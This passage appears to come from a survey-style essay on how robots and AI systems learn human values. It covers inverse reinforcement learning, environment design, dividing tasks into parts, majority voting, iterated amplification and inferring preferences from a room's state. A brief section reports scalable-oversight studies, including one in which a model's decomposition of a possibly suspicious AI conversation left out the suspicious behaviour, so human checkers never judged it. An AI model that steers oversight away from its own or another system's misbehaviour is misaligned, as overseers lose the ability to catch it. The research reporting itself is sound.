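The designer can also vary the surroundings and leave the goal alone. In a maze with three equally good exits, a person always walks to the nearest one, so a thousand demonstrations reveal nothing about the other two. If a wall blocks the nearest exit, she will reveal another. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot decide where to put the walls. It repeats four steps:

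1. Use the demonstrations so far to estimate how probable each reward function is.
2. For every available environment, find the policy with the lowest expected regret under that belief.
3. Choose the environment in which even this policy has the highest expected regret.
4. Watch the person there and update the belief.

In symbols, the robot chooses the environment T that solves

max over T of min over π of E[ V*(R, T) − V^π(R, T) ]

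V* is the value of the best policy for reward function R, V^π is the value of policy π, and the average is over the robot's belief about R.

Suppose that in the changed paperclip task the robot has seen an expert make two staples, so θ is below 1/2. The robot has nothing left to learn from the two-item task, because two staples are best for every remaining θ. In the task with large batches, its best plan is 90 staples, which still has an expected regret of 5/18. The rule therefore selects the large batches next, even though nobody has told the robot what θ is. If the highest expected regret falls to zero, the robot can act optimally in every available environment by using its average estimate of the reward.

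The robot chose mazes with three goals and some strips of lava, and saw two demonstrations in each. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. Robots that used one fixed maze or random ones missed some of the goals. Some of the random mazes had no route to any goal.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tried a faster, approximate version on a continuous maze and three simulated bodies that hop, run or swim. Each robot learned from 50 demonstrations, and the researchers tested it in environments with different walls, gravity or body parts. A score of 100 matches the expert, and 0 matches random movement.

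| How the robot learned | Maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen by the rule | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| IRL, environments chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| IRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Learning from several environments beat IRL in a single environment in all or nearly all cases. Choosing the environments carefully helped in the maze and the swimmer but not in the other two tasks, so variety may provide much of the benefit. In the swimmer, changing the environment hardly affected which movements were right, and plain copying did best.

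In the newest method, from *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the robot first tries every available environment in turn, then picks the one that should add the most to what it already knows. The method also guarantees that the worst loss across the environments then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. After the first phase, that rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are, so a large and mostly repetitive collection doesn't slow the robot's learning.

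In one test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase learned as much from 20 demonstrations as a robot that took the mazes in turn learned from 100. This version often picked mazes with no reachable goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in them, which showed that all the ordinary squares were worth the same. A real person in an impossible maze might do anything, including give up, so learning from such mazes depends heavily on the model of the expert.

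If none of the available environments reveals some part of the reward, the robot can't learn it however many demonstrations it sees, and it may fail in a new environment where that part matters. For example, a coffee robot that has only seen its owner in kitchens with heated cupboards can't tell whether she would take the trouble to warm a mug.

Sometimes the robot can change the environment just by behaving differently. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) points out that a robot that commits to a policy in a shared task in effect designs the environment in which the human acts. If the coffee robot does everything except warm the mug, its owner's next move shows whether she cares about having the mug warmed.

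### Curricula for teachers who already know the answer

A related group of methods solves a different problem. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) models a teacher who knows the target parameter and how the robot updates its estimate. She watches the robot's progress and picks each demonstration to bring the estimate as close as possible to the target. If her demonstrations are varied enough, the number she needs grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

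Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, remove the need to know how the robot updates. Their teacher picks the demonstration with the highest ratio

(probability under the teacher's policy) / (probability under the robot's policy)

For example, if she would warm the mug 90% of the time and the robot 10%, the ratio is 9. If she would use the blue cup 60% of the time and the robot 50%, the ratio is 1.2, so she should demonstrate warming the mug.

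Both methods start from a policy that someone has already computed from the true reward. They suit a company that has a good driving program and wants to train another program, or a human student, quickly. They don't help a woman who likes staples slightly better but can't say how much, because she can't supply that policy. The designer can't supply it either, since the robot was supposed to find out θ. Yengera and colleagues also describe a version without a teacher, in which the robot puts existing demonstrations into a useful order. This version needs a measure of difficulty designed for the task, and it can't add information that the demonstrations lack.

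### Showing her what the robot expects

A person who can't predict what the robot will infer could find out by watching it. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), the robot indicates its prediction of the teacher's next action, so she can see what it has learned incorrectly while she is still teaching.

The researchers asked 87 people online to teach a virtual robot to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring in the bin of the same shape. Each person taught once without feedback and once with it. When feedback was on, the robot moved to the bin it expected before the person's choice took effect. The result depended on what was wrong with the robot:

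| The robot | Effect of feedback on what it learned | Effect on the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Had no initial preference among the rules | No clear difference | Judged its understanding more accurately |
| Strongly expected the nearest bin | It learned more | Gave more outer-ring examples |
| Couldn't perceive shape | It learned less | Gave more examples, but judged its understanding of the shape rule more accurately |

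In the last row, people kept teaching the shape rule until they realised that the robot could never learn it. Feedback can't add a feature that the robot lacks, but it can show people that they need to tell the designer about it.

Huang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a physical robot that looked at the bin it expected. Only nine of the 17 participants understood what the look meant. Others thought the robot was watching the object or nodding. Feedback helped the robot learn more only when its teacher had understood it, so a designer would probably do better to explain the signal. All participants knew the sorting rules in advance, so the experiments didn't test whether feedback helps people convey preferences they can't describe.

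### Costs, artificial choices and repeated errors

Moving a wall in a simulated maze is easy, but few people would rebuild a kitchen to give a robot more informative demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests laboratories and driving simulators, where changing an object's weight or the state of the road takes little effort compared with the time an expert must give. When the environment is hard to change, the robot can collect several demonstrations between changes, up to a limit, without weakening the guarantee. Computing time also matters, because in the approximate version of environment design, doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the number of policies the robot must compute.

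Letting the robot set the tasks can also make teaching unpleasant for people. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who lost control of the teaching felt frustrated and disengaged. Dividing an existing task into parts would at least keep the work familiar.

People may express different values in an artificial task than in a real one. A woman choosing between pictures of 90 staples and a mixed batch faces no consequences, and she might choose differently if she had to store them. Making the choice real solves this, but then the learning phase uses as much material as the job. The designer could compromise by using small, real batches in the same proportions. A choice between nine staples and five of each has the same boundary, θ = 4/9, at a tenth of the size.

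The hardest problem is an error that she repeats in every task. Suppose θ is 0.48, but the paperclips are always on the right and, like the shoppers with the stockings, she favours whatever is on the right. If she chooses as though θ were 0.58, she takes the 90 paperclips, which are worth only 43.2 to her, and the robot copies her instead of making the mixed batch worth 50. The binary search fails too, because after seven answers consistent with this error it settles within 0.01 of 0.58 instead of 0.48.

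Informative tasks may even make such errors more frequent, because they offer the woman options of almost equal value, where a small bias or a moment's inattention is most likely to decide her choice. Swapping the two sides would expose this particular bias, but the designer has to suspect a bias to know what to vary. If the woman overrates paperclips wherever they are, every task will lead to the same wrong answer.

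## Does dividing a task into parts make demonstrations more useful?

A designer can also keep the original task and divide it into parts. The woman making coffee could show the robot how she grinds the beans, then how she fills the machine, then how she pours. The robot would learn from each part separately and combine the results.

### What division changes

Dividing a task into parts gives the robot less behaviour to interpret at a time. Suppose making coffee takes 20 steps, and the demonstrator could do each step in three ways. A robot that treats the whole demonstration as a single choice has to compare it with 3²⁰ possible routines, or about 3.5 billion. If it takes the steps one by one, it has only 60 actions to consider.

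Dividing a task also makes mistakes easier to locate. If the coffee tastes bitter, the mistake may be in any of the 20 steps, but someone who looks at the ground beans before brewing can tell whether the grinding went wrong. A person may also be able to judge the parts even when she can't judge the whole. For example, the owner who approved a house with hidden flaws might have noticed bad wiring if she had seen it before the walls were closed up.

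Dividing a task helps when the behaviour is too long or too error-prone, but it doesn't make correct choices more informative about what the expert values. In the office-supplies game, an expert who only slightly prefers staples would make a staple in each of two separate demonstrations, and the robot still wouldn't learn how weak her preference is.

### Twenty steps and a majority vote

Suppose she gets each of the 20 steps wrong 5% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that a whole demonstration is flawless is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Now suppose she shows each step three times and the robot adopts whatever it sees at least twice. The chance that it learns a given step correctly is

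0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.99275

and 0.99275²⁰ is 86%.

This gain requires a vote on each step as well as repeated demonstrations. If the robot instead compared three whole demonstrations, it would find two flawless, matching ones only 29% of the time, which is worse than trusting a single demonstration. One mistake makes a whole demonstration unusable, but when the robot takes a vote on each step, it can still use the other 19 steps.

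The vote removes only mistakes that vary from one showing to the next. Suppose instead that each step has a 5% chance of being one she always gets wrong in the same way, out of habit. All three showings of that step then contain the same mistake, so the vote keeps it, and the chance of a flawless result is back to 36%.

| What she shows, and how she errs | Chance that the robot learns all 20 steps correctly |
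|---|---|
| The whole task once | 36% |
| The whole task three times, with a vote on the whole | 29% |
| Each step three times, all errors random | 86% |
| Each step three times, half the errors habitual | 58% |
| Each step three times, all errors habitual | 36% |

Taking a majority vote across repeated demonstrations can make the result less accurate. If the demonstrator gets a particular step wrong 60% of the time, always in the same way, the majority of three demonstrations is right only 35% of the time, compared with 40% for a single demonstration.

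Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a more efficient vote, with language models in place of a human. They kept asking for answers to each step until one answer was ahead by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of getting all s steps right is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

In the coffee example, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 95% chance of learning all 20 steps. This takes an average of 2.2 showings per step, fewer than the three per step that gave an 86% chance.

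Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that earlier researchers tested on the whole puzzle began to fail beyond five or six discs. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to a small model, accepted a move only when it led by three votes, and completed the puzzle without error. They needed a lead of three because, according to the formula, a model with an error rate of one in 1,000 would complete the puzzle about 35% of the time with a lead of two and 99.9% of the time with a lead of three.

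Even here, the errors weren't fully independent. A few steps were unusually hard for the model for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers threw out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these suggested that the model had become confused. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two answers were both wrong. A robot could similarly ignore a demonstration during which the phone rang. But it wouldn't catch errors caused by habit this way, because a person following a habit shows no sign of confusion.

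### Subgoals marked by a person

An early way to divide demonstrations for IRL was to have a person mark the places the robot must pass through. A robot going from one room to another, for example, has to use the doorway. Pan and Shen (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method around such subgoals:

1. A person gives one or two full demonstrations and marks the subgoals.
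2. The robot tries to reach each subgoal in turn.
3. If it takes too long over one part, the person demonstrates that part only. "Too long" means between 5 and 20 steps more than the shortest route, depending on the difficulty of the task.
4. The robot updates its estimate of the reward, using its own failures as examples of what to avoid.

They tested this on grids of 12 × 12, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 cells and on a simulated parking task with about 5,000 states. Robots taught with subgoals generally needed fewer demonstrated steps to reach a given level of performance than robots that learned from full demonstrations, whether those came all at once or after each failure. Randomly placed subgoals worked on the smallest grid, where they often happened to fall near the important places, but failed on the 16 × 16 grid.

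People supplied only the subgoals, and a shortest-path algorithm produced the demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows that dividing a task saves effort when the demonstrator is perfect, but not how much it helps when the demonstrator makes mistakes.

The method has another drawback for value learning. Pan and Shen argue that the robot should learn a higher reward for subgoals, such as a doorway, than for the places around them. This gets the robot through the doorway, but it also teaches the robot to value standing there, which people don't. In a house with a different layout, the robot might go out of its way to reach a doorway.

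### A reward function for each environment

Designers who write reward functions by hand have a similar problem. They adjust the numbers until the robot behaves well in one room, and find that it now behaves badly in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward function for each environment and had the robot work out what the functions had in common.

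Suppose a robot carries coffee across a house, and each tile it crosses has a cost of 1. In the kitchen, it can cross four squares of rug or go around over six tiles. The designer sets the cost of a rug square at 5, and the robot goes around, as she wanted. In the hall, it can cross four squares of rug or twelve tiles. She sets the cost at 2, and the robot crosses the rug, also as she wanted. Although 5 and 2 conflict, a single rug cost could explain both routes. Going around the kitchen rug is best if a rug square costs more than 1.5, and crossing the hall rug is best if it costs less than 3, so the true cost is probably between 1.5 and 3.

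The robot therefore looks at the route each reward function produces and ignores the numbers themselves. If θ̃ is the designer's reward function for environment M, and ξ is the best route in M according to θ̃, the model is

P(θ̃ | θ, M) ∝ exp(β R(ξ; θ))

Noisy rationality applies to the designer too. She is more likely to write a reward function if the route it produces is good by her true values θ. The robot multiplies these probabilities across environments, combines them with its prior, and plans with the average θ. In a room without vases, the weight for vases doesn't affect the route, so the robot learns nothing from it.

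Ratner and colleagues compared this method with writing one reward function for all the environments. Thirty people designed rewards for grid worlds, and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants adjusted the rewards with sliders and could see the resulting route. They found separate design much easier, and on average it took 51.4% less time and reduced the robot's regret in new environments by 69.8%. Separate design still had lower regret when the robot applied the same statistical inference to the single reward function, so the inference doesn't fully explain the advantage.

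In further experiments with five kinds of terrain in total, separate design had a clear advantage when each environment contained three or four of them. Both methods were easy when each environment contained only two, and when each contained all five, a single environment was as hard as the whole problem. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

The sliders require only modest self-knowledge, since a designer can try settings until she recognises a good route. The experiments required even less, because the experimenters showed participants the route they were supposed to produce. Participants didn't have to decide what they wanted, which a woman with θ near one half finds hard.

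### From questions to whole books

Some tasks are too large for a person to demonstrate or judge, such as comparing two plans for a city's public transport. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a method for such tasks called iterated amplification. A person divides a question into smaller ones, several copies of an AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly. This makes it a better assistant, so the person can use it on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

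One of the five test tasks was to find where an item ends up after someone shuffles 64 items the same way many times. To find an item's position after 32 shuffles, the system works out where it is after 16, and then where an item starting from there would be after 16 more. Learning these tasks from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Learning how to divide them took between 6,000 and 24,000 examples, and the system did almost as well with modestly more training.

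A short program divided the tasks in these tests, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can divide real tasks. They also explain that, to learn values for tasks beyond human ability, IRL would need a model of what people would want if they could think better, and we can't tell from people's behaviour which model is right. Iterated amplification avoids this inference because the person expresses her values in how she combines the answers. In the transport example, she decides how much a shorter journey is worth compared with a lower cost. The system learns her weighting, even if it is a bad one.

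Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried recursive division with real people and a real task. A program cut each book into an average of about 200 passages. A model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. At each level, people wrote example summaries or picked the better of two. They judged each summary against the text the model had received, so they didn't need to read the book. Collecting the same kind of data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

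Two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated summaries of it. The best model got 6 out of 7 for just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 for more than 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than human-written ones. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes from all the levels accumulated. If each round of summarising kept 90% of what mattered, four rounds would keep only 66%.

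### People and AI systems on divided tasks

Models can now do much of the dividing themselves. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested how well people work with the resulting parts. They used 191 questions about which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. The model divided each question into parts, about nine on average, then answered every part and stated its confidence. People answered the parts where its confidence was below 80%, and the model combined the answers.

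| Kind of question | Change in accuracy compared with unaided people |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts | +25 points |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 points |
| Facts that require a search | +10 points |
| Detecting deception | 0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 points |

These numbers are rough, since only about 15 of the questions came from GPQA Diamond. The largest gain, on questions about long texts, is weak evidence about the value of human help, because people had to answer only 0.5% of the parts. The failure on deception is more instructive. When asked to divide a conversation in which an AI system might be acting suspiciously, the model produced parts about the topic, such as gardening. None of the parts covered whether the system was behaving suspiciously, so people never got to judge that.

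A larger experiment found that dividing a task can make people repeat a model's mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions and records of AI systems acting unsafely. A Gemini model from Google divided the items into parts and filled in answers where it was confident, and people could change those answers. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time without this help and 64.5% with it.

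This small gain combines two larger, opposite changes. People's accuracy rose by 11.5 points on items that Gemini got right by itself, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items it got wrong. In one set of questions, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly checked its work instead of doing their own. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison between groups does not establish that the assistance caused the difference.

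The pattern is what we would expect from the 20-step example. A second vote is valuable if its errors are independent of the first vote's errors. When people worked without help, the correlation between their errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two different models, so a person made a better second voter than another model did. A person loses this advantage if she sees the model's answer and goes along with it. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for her judgement before showing her any advice, but they haven't tested this yet.

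Making errors easier to find may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the steps of an AI agent that used a computer to answer questions. An interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions made people faster at finding errors and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

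Dividing a task can also let each part go to someone who knows about it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions that no single expert can answer. A heart specialist, for example, may be sure that a patient's problem isn't the heart without knowing what it is. The paper shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial answers. Suppose each question has four options, and experts rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. If they rule out the system's answer 10% of the time, the system must be wrong 30% of the time, because the experts catch only a third of its errors. This works for questions with a fixed set of answers, but it's less clear how it would apply to someone's values.

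### Who names the parts?

The main objection to dividing a task is that someone has to know its parts. Experts leave out many steps when they describe a task, as the studies of surgeons showed. If the barista forgets to mention that she tastes the espresso, nobody will demonstrate or check that step, however often she repeats the others.

One reply is that the list of parts can be incomplete or clumsy and still be useful. Christiano and colleagues point out that in iterated amplification, the answers to the smaller questions need only help somewhat with the larger one. The robot's failures can also reveal a missing part. In Pan and Shen's method, a robot that gets stuck receives a new demonstration at that point, so a person who forgot to mention the coffee machine's safety catch would soon discover the omission. But this works only for essential steps. A robot that skips warming the mug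 will still produce coffee, so nothing will prompt the person to mention that step.

Dividing a task by a fixed rule requires no self-knowledge, as when Wu and colleagues cut books into passages by length. But the passages can lack context needed to interpret them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he means a dance, but the model was given only the passage, and its output described a proposal of marriage.

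The robot might also discover the parts itself. Pan and Shen define subgoals as the states that all successful routes share, so the robot could compare several demonstrations and keep whatever appears in every one. The doorway appears on every trip to the kitchen. If she passes the window on half of those trips, the chance that it appears in all of five demonstrations is 1/32, or about 3%. However, this method would also keep any habit she never breaks, and it would miss the doorway if the room had two. Pan and Shen leave automatic division to future work.

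Meyerson and colleagues tried a more general approach in a preliminary experiment. Some copies of a model proposed ways to split a problem in two, and others voted on the proposals. More copies solved the smallest pieces and voted on how to combine them. The method gave promising results on multiplying large numbers. But multiplication has a right answer and well-known parts, and in their main experiment the researchers supplied both the strategy and the steps. If most copies of a model had overlooked the same question when dividing up the conversation about gardening, a vote among them would not have corrected the omission.

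### Good parts and a bad whole

Some tasks can't be divided without losing something important. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which love or resentment builds up through small details. Each detail is too minor to include in its chapter's summary, so the book's main theme never reaches the final summary. In a mystery, the importance of an early detail may not be clear until the end. The summaries in their study often read like lists of events, even when the individual parts were good.

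Preferences can have the same problem. Suppose a woman's breakfasts are worth this much to her:

| | Toast | Cake |
|---|---|---|
| Plain coffee | 2 | 3 |
| Sweet coffee | 3 | 1 |

The robot learns about drinks by watching her choose between the two coffees with toast, and she takes the sweet one. It learns about food by watching her choose between toast and cake with plain coffee, and she takes the cake. Each change adds one point, so a robot that adds them up expects sweet coffee with cake to be worth 4, but it is the worst of the four breakfasts. Both demonstrations are flawless and she knows exactly what she likes. The robot goes wrong because it assumes that the parts are independent.

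She could correct it by judging one complete breakfast. For a longer task, a designer would want her to judge some complete routines as well as the parts, but Wu and colleagues found it hard to train their model at the higher levels, where the inputs already contained mistakes from earlier steps. Checking combinations also takes time. Twenty parts form 190 pairs, and if each part has two versions, there are more than a million complete routines. The designer has to guess which parts affect each other, and the woman may not know until she tries them together, as with the sweet coffee and the cake.

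## What can a robot learn from the physical environment instead?

When a woman shows her robot how to make coffee, the robot can learn that the button with the steam symbol heats the milk and that she likes hot milk. It could learn what the button does without her, by pressing it.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he distinguishes between two kinds of information. Objective information is about how the world will unfold, perhaps in response to the robot's actions, and normative information is about how to value the possible results. The robot needs both, but people can convey only a limited amount of normative information, so it would help if the robot could get some of what it needs from its surroundings. Researchers have proposed three ways to do this.

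| What the robot learns from | What it can learn about how the world works | What it can learn about what she values |
|---|---|---|
| The state in which people left a room | Little, since it needs this knowledge to interpret the room | Preferences that people acted on |
| Its own trials | How objects and machines respond | Nothing |
| Measured outcomes | Which actions improve the measurement | Only what went into the choice of measurement |

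### Why an intact vase is evidence

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes an imaginary case in which Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. A robot that earns reward only for reaching the door takes the shortest route and breaks the vase. But Alice had been walking around that room before the robot arrived, and the vase was still intact, so she had probably been taking care not to break it.

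AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. Anyone who finds one knows not to knock it down, because someone must have built it and wouldn't have taken that much trouble without caring about the result.

Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that the people in a house care about a vase and that they don't. People who care never break it. Careless people break it with a probability of 0.2 each time they pass, and the household has passed it 10 times. The chance that it would survive careless people is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they care is now

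0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.107) ≈ 0.90

If they kept the vase in a locked cabinet, it would be intact whether they cared about it or not, so the probability that they care would stay at 50%. If they had passed it only once, the probability would be 56%, and after 20 passes it would be 99%. The robot therefore has to know how easily vases break and how often people go near them before it can learn anything about people's values from an intact vase.

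### Adding up the possible pasts

The robot usually doesn't know what people did before it arrived. Shah and colleagues have it consider every history that could have led to the state it finds, s₀:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ), over all histories that end in s₀

The probability of each history depends on how the world works and on the human model, here noisy rationality. The robot looks for the θ that makes s₀ most probable, allowing for its prior. In effect, it runs IRL on every possible history, counting the more probable ones more heavily. It then adds the inferred reward to the reward for following Alice's instructions, with a weight that sets how much the instructions matter.

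Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated grid worlds against three other robots. The first only followed instructions. The second was also penalized for changing anything from how it found it, and the third for making states unreachable, as breaking a vase does.

| Task | Instructions only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for unreachable states | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
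| Reach the door without breaking a vase | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Reach the door without breaking a moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Pick apples without instructions | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Keep a battery-powered train running, as instructed | Succeeded | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeded |
| Keep it running without instructions | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
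| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

The robot penalized for any change immediately broke the moving train to keep it in place. The robot that inferred preferences from the state of the environment ignored the train's position, because Alice's preferences didn't help explain it. In the apple task, this robot picked apples because it found two in a basket that had been empty when Alice started. In the battery task, one of the two batteries was gone and the train was running, so it inferred that using up batteries was acceptable.

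Its one failure resembles the case of the locked cabinet. Alice had started in a corner, and no sensible route from there to her goal went near the vase, so the robot learned nothing about the vase and broke it. When the researchers didn't tell the robot where Alice had started, it considered starting points from which she would have had to walk around the vase, and so the robot avoided the vase too.

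When the robot knew where Alice had started, it also inferred that she slightly liked carpets, only because most routes to her door crossed one. It no longer inferred this when it considered other starting points. In other circumstances, a carpet can be real evidence of what people prefer. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, people could have reached a goal by a paved path or across a carpet, and the carpet shows no wear, so they must have been avoiding it.

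The robot also needs a rough idea of how long people have been there. If it assumes too short a time, it can't tell which of many possible goals Alice's few actions served. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what not to break, but it underestimates how much she values what she was working towards. For example, if it assumes she had 100 steps and sees that she picked only two apples, it will infer that she hardly cares about apples, since she could have picked many more.

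Some preferences leave no such evidence. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the air but didn't put it there, so this robot wouldn't infer that they want it. Evidence can also be ambiguous. In the battery task, the robot also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because using up a battery to run a train leaves almost the same state as getting rid of it.

### Learning a skill from one snapshot

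Adding up every history is possible only in a very small world. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, found a way to work with samples instead. Their robot learns two models that run backwards in time. One guesses what the person just did, and the other guesses what the world was like before she did it. The robot then repeats three steps:

1. Simulate backwards from the observed state to a possible earlier one.
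2. From there, simulate forwards what someone with the currently estimated reward would do.
3. Raise the reward for features that are more common in the backward simulation, and lower it for features that are more common in the forward one.

For example, suppose the robot currently estimates that Alice wants the vase broken. The forward simulation ends with a broken vase, but the backward one has no broken vase because it started from an intact one. The robot therefore lowers its estimate of how much she values broken vases.

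The researchers tested the method on simulated bodies. They trained a program on the true reward, took one snapshot of it in action, and gave the robot only that snapshot and a simulator. They compared the result with a simpler robot that tried to stay in states similar to the snapshot. The table shows average scores.

| Task | Program trained on the true reward | Simulating the past | Staying similar to the snapshot |
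|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Hop forwards | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

The simpler robot did better at running and hopping, probably because a snapshot includes velocities as well as positions, so one of a body moving at speed almost specifies the task. Simulating the past was necessary for the pole and for a harder skill, balancing a simplified two-legged cheetah on its front leg. A robot that simulated the past learned this fairly well from one snapshot, though it sometimes fell over. Jumping took 50 snapshots, perhaps because one snapshot of a body in mid-air doesn't show how it got there.

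These experiments tested the method under favourable conditions, because every snapshot came from a program that was good at its task. People's homes don't always reflect what they want. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it.

Suppose people as busy as Bob leave a room messy 80% of the time if they like it tidy and 90% of the time if they don't care. If the robot starts out thinking the two equally likely, the mess raises the probability that he doesn't care from 50% to only 53%. But if the robot doesn't know he is busy, it may expect people who like tidy rooms to leave a mess only 10% of the time, and then it puts the probability at 90%. The room is a record of behaviour, so the robot needs outside assumptions to interpret it, just as it does when it watches someone directly. The method also assumes that one person produced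 the state. In a shared kitchen, the mugs may be on the high shelf because someone else put them there.

### Rooms that people arranged on purpose

A robot can avoid some of this guesswork if it knows that people arranged things deliberately. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 people online to organise household objects in places such as a fridge, a pantry or a bathroom cabinet. Each person arranged six sets of objects in the same place. The robot had to look at some of a person's arrangements and then add new objects to a partly filled one.

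Methods that used both the earlier arrangements and the objects already in place did better than methods that used only one of them. A person might put the peanut butter on different shelves at different times because she wants it next to the bread. A robot that learned a fixed shelf for each object would miss this, and one that saw only an almost empty pantry would have little information to use. Real people's arrangements were also less consistent than those that followed fixed rules, such as putting all the eggs on the top door shelf, so people's preferences are harder to learn.

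People can also correct a robot by changing its surroundings. Someone who pushes a robot's arm away from her laptop also changes the arm's height, speed and distance from the table, so the robot can't tell which change she wanted. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that she move an object instead, while the robot's motion stays the same. If she moves the laptop, only the laptop's position can explain her correction.

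She can also use edits to express preferences about how objects relate to each other. For example, she can move a full mug away from the laptop to show a preference that she couldn't show by pushing the robot's arm. Ngui and colleagues show that a robot can learn preferences from edits that it can't learn from corrections to its motion alone. Like someone choosing between two batches of office supplies, she only has to recognise an arrangement she likes. But an edit made for the robot's benefit is still a form of human teaching, so the robot can learn from it only if she makes the effort.

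### Finding out how things work by trial

A robot that learns about the world by itself needs less from a demonstration. In the earlier example with 20 steps, occasional slips spoiled most demonstrations. If the robot already knows how to grind, fill and pour, the person demonstrating only has to show what kind of coffee she wants, and a slip with the grinder doesn't matter. The robot can also more easily recognise a mistake that comes from a false belief, as long as it doesn't assume that she knows everything it knows.

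A robot can learn from failed attempts how its actions affect the physical world. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a robot that plans new tasks using a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of the robot's actions. The researchers trained the model first on simulated tasks, then briefly on 10 recordings of a real robot exploring and failing. A robot that imitated those recordings would risk learning to fail. But a failed grasp shows what the robot's movements do to a can just as well as a successful one does, though it doesn't show whether anyone wants the can moved.

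*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) measures how much practice can add to demonstrations. Its robot first learned four tasks by imitation, from 40 to 200 demonstrations each, and succeeded in 43.4% of attempts on average. After reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward, with feedback from a world model, its success rate rose to 75.1%, compared with 61.4% for the best rival system. The demonstrations had already established which tasks people wanted done, so the robot was learning only how to do them.

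Learning by trial and error can do damage. Suppose a robot tries to confirm that a careless pass breaks a vase one time in five. After 25 careless passes, it would have broken about five vases, and its estimate would still typically be off by around eight percentage points. To know that this experiment is a bad idea, the robot would already have to know that people value vases. A simulator would let it learn the breakage rate without breaking real vases, but only if someone had already built the fragility of vases into the simulator.

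Learning more about the world lets a robot do more, which can also make it more dangerous if it knows little about people's values. Hadfield-Menell suggested to Filan that a system should limit some of its behaviour, such as how quickly it changes the world, according to how much it knows about people's goals. By that rule, a robot that has learned how to rewire a kitchen shouldn't start until it knows more about what its owner wants.

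### Training on results instead of demonstrations

The most ambitious proposal is to stop relying on human examples and judgements for most of the training. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems will learn mainly from what happens when they act. They mainly criticise current practice for relying on what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an action without seeing its consequences. A system that learns from such judgements can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate.

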